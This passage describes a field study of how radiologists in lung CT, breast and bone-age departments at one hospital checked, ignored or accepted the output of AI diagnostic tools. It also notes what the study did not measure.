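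The lung radiologists examined what the AI had found. Its results differed from theirs in most of the observed cases, usually because it had marked a spot that the radiologist hadn't. The radiologist would zoom in on that spot, scroll through the neighboring slices of the CT scan, adjust the contrast and compare the scan with older ones. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another quickly recognized two marks as normal bits of bone.

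Radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments did not investigate the AI's results in this way. Lebovitz and colleagues describe them as either regularly ignoring the AI or accepting its output without much reflection.

Attitudes toward AI don't seem to explain the difference, because radiologists in all three departments held similar views about adopting it. Senior and junior radiologists also used the tools in similar ways. All three tools used neural networks, had high reported accuracy and gave no reasons for their results. The departments did differ in how much further analysis their images allowed. A CT scan contains many thin slices that a radiologist can view from several angles, whereas mammograms and ordinary X-rays offer less to explore. Radiologists may have investigated the AI's results only where they had a good way of doing so. But these were three departments of one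 hospital, and they differed in other ways as well.

Even the lung radiologists checked selectively. When the AI agreed with them, they quickly moved on to the final report. One said that if neither the radiologist nor the AI saw any nodules, "then okay, we're good!" This saves time, but any nodule that both missed goes undetected. When the AI disagreed with them, they looked again and could correct either its mistake or their own.

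Radiologists who ignored the AI had still studied the images themselves, so they weren't neglecting the patient, but they gave up a chance to find something they had missed. The researchers observed how radiologists reached their diagnoses but did not measure how often those diagnoses were right, so we don't know how many errors the lung radiologists' extra work prevented or how many the other departments missed.
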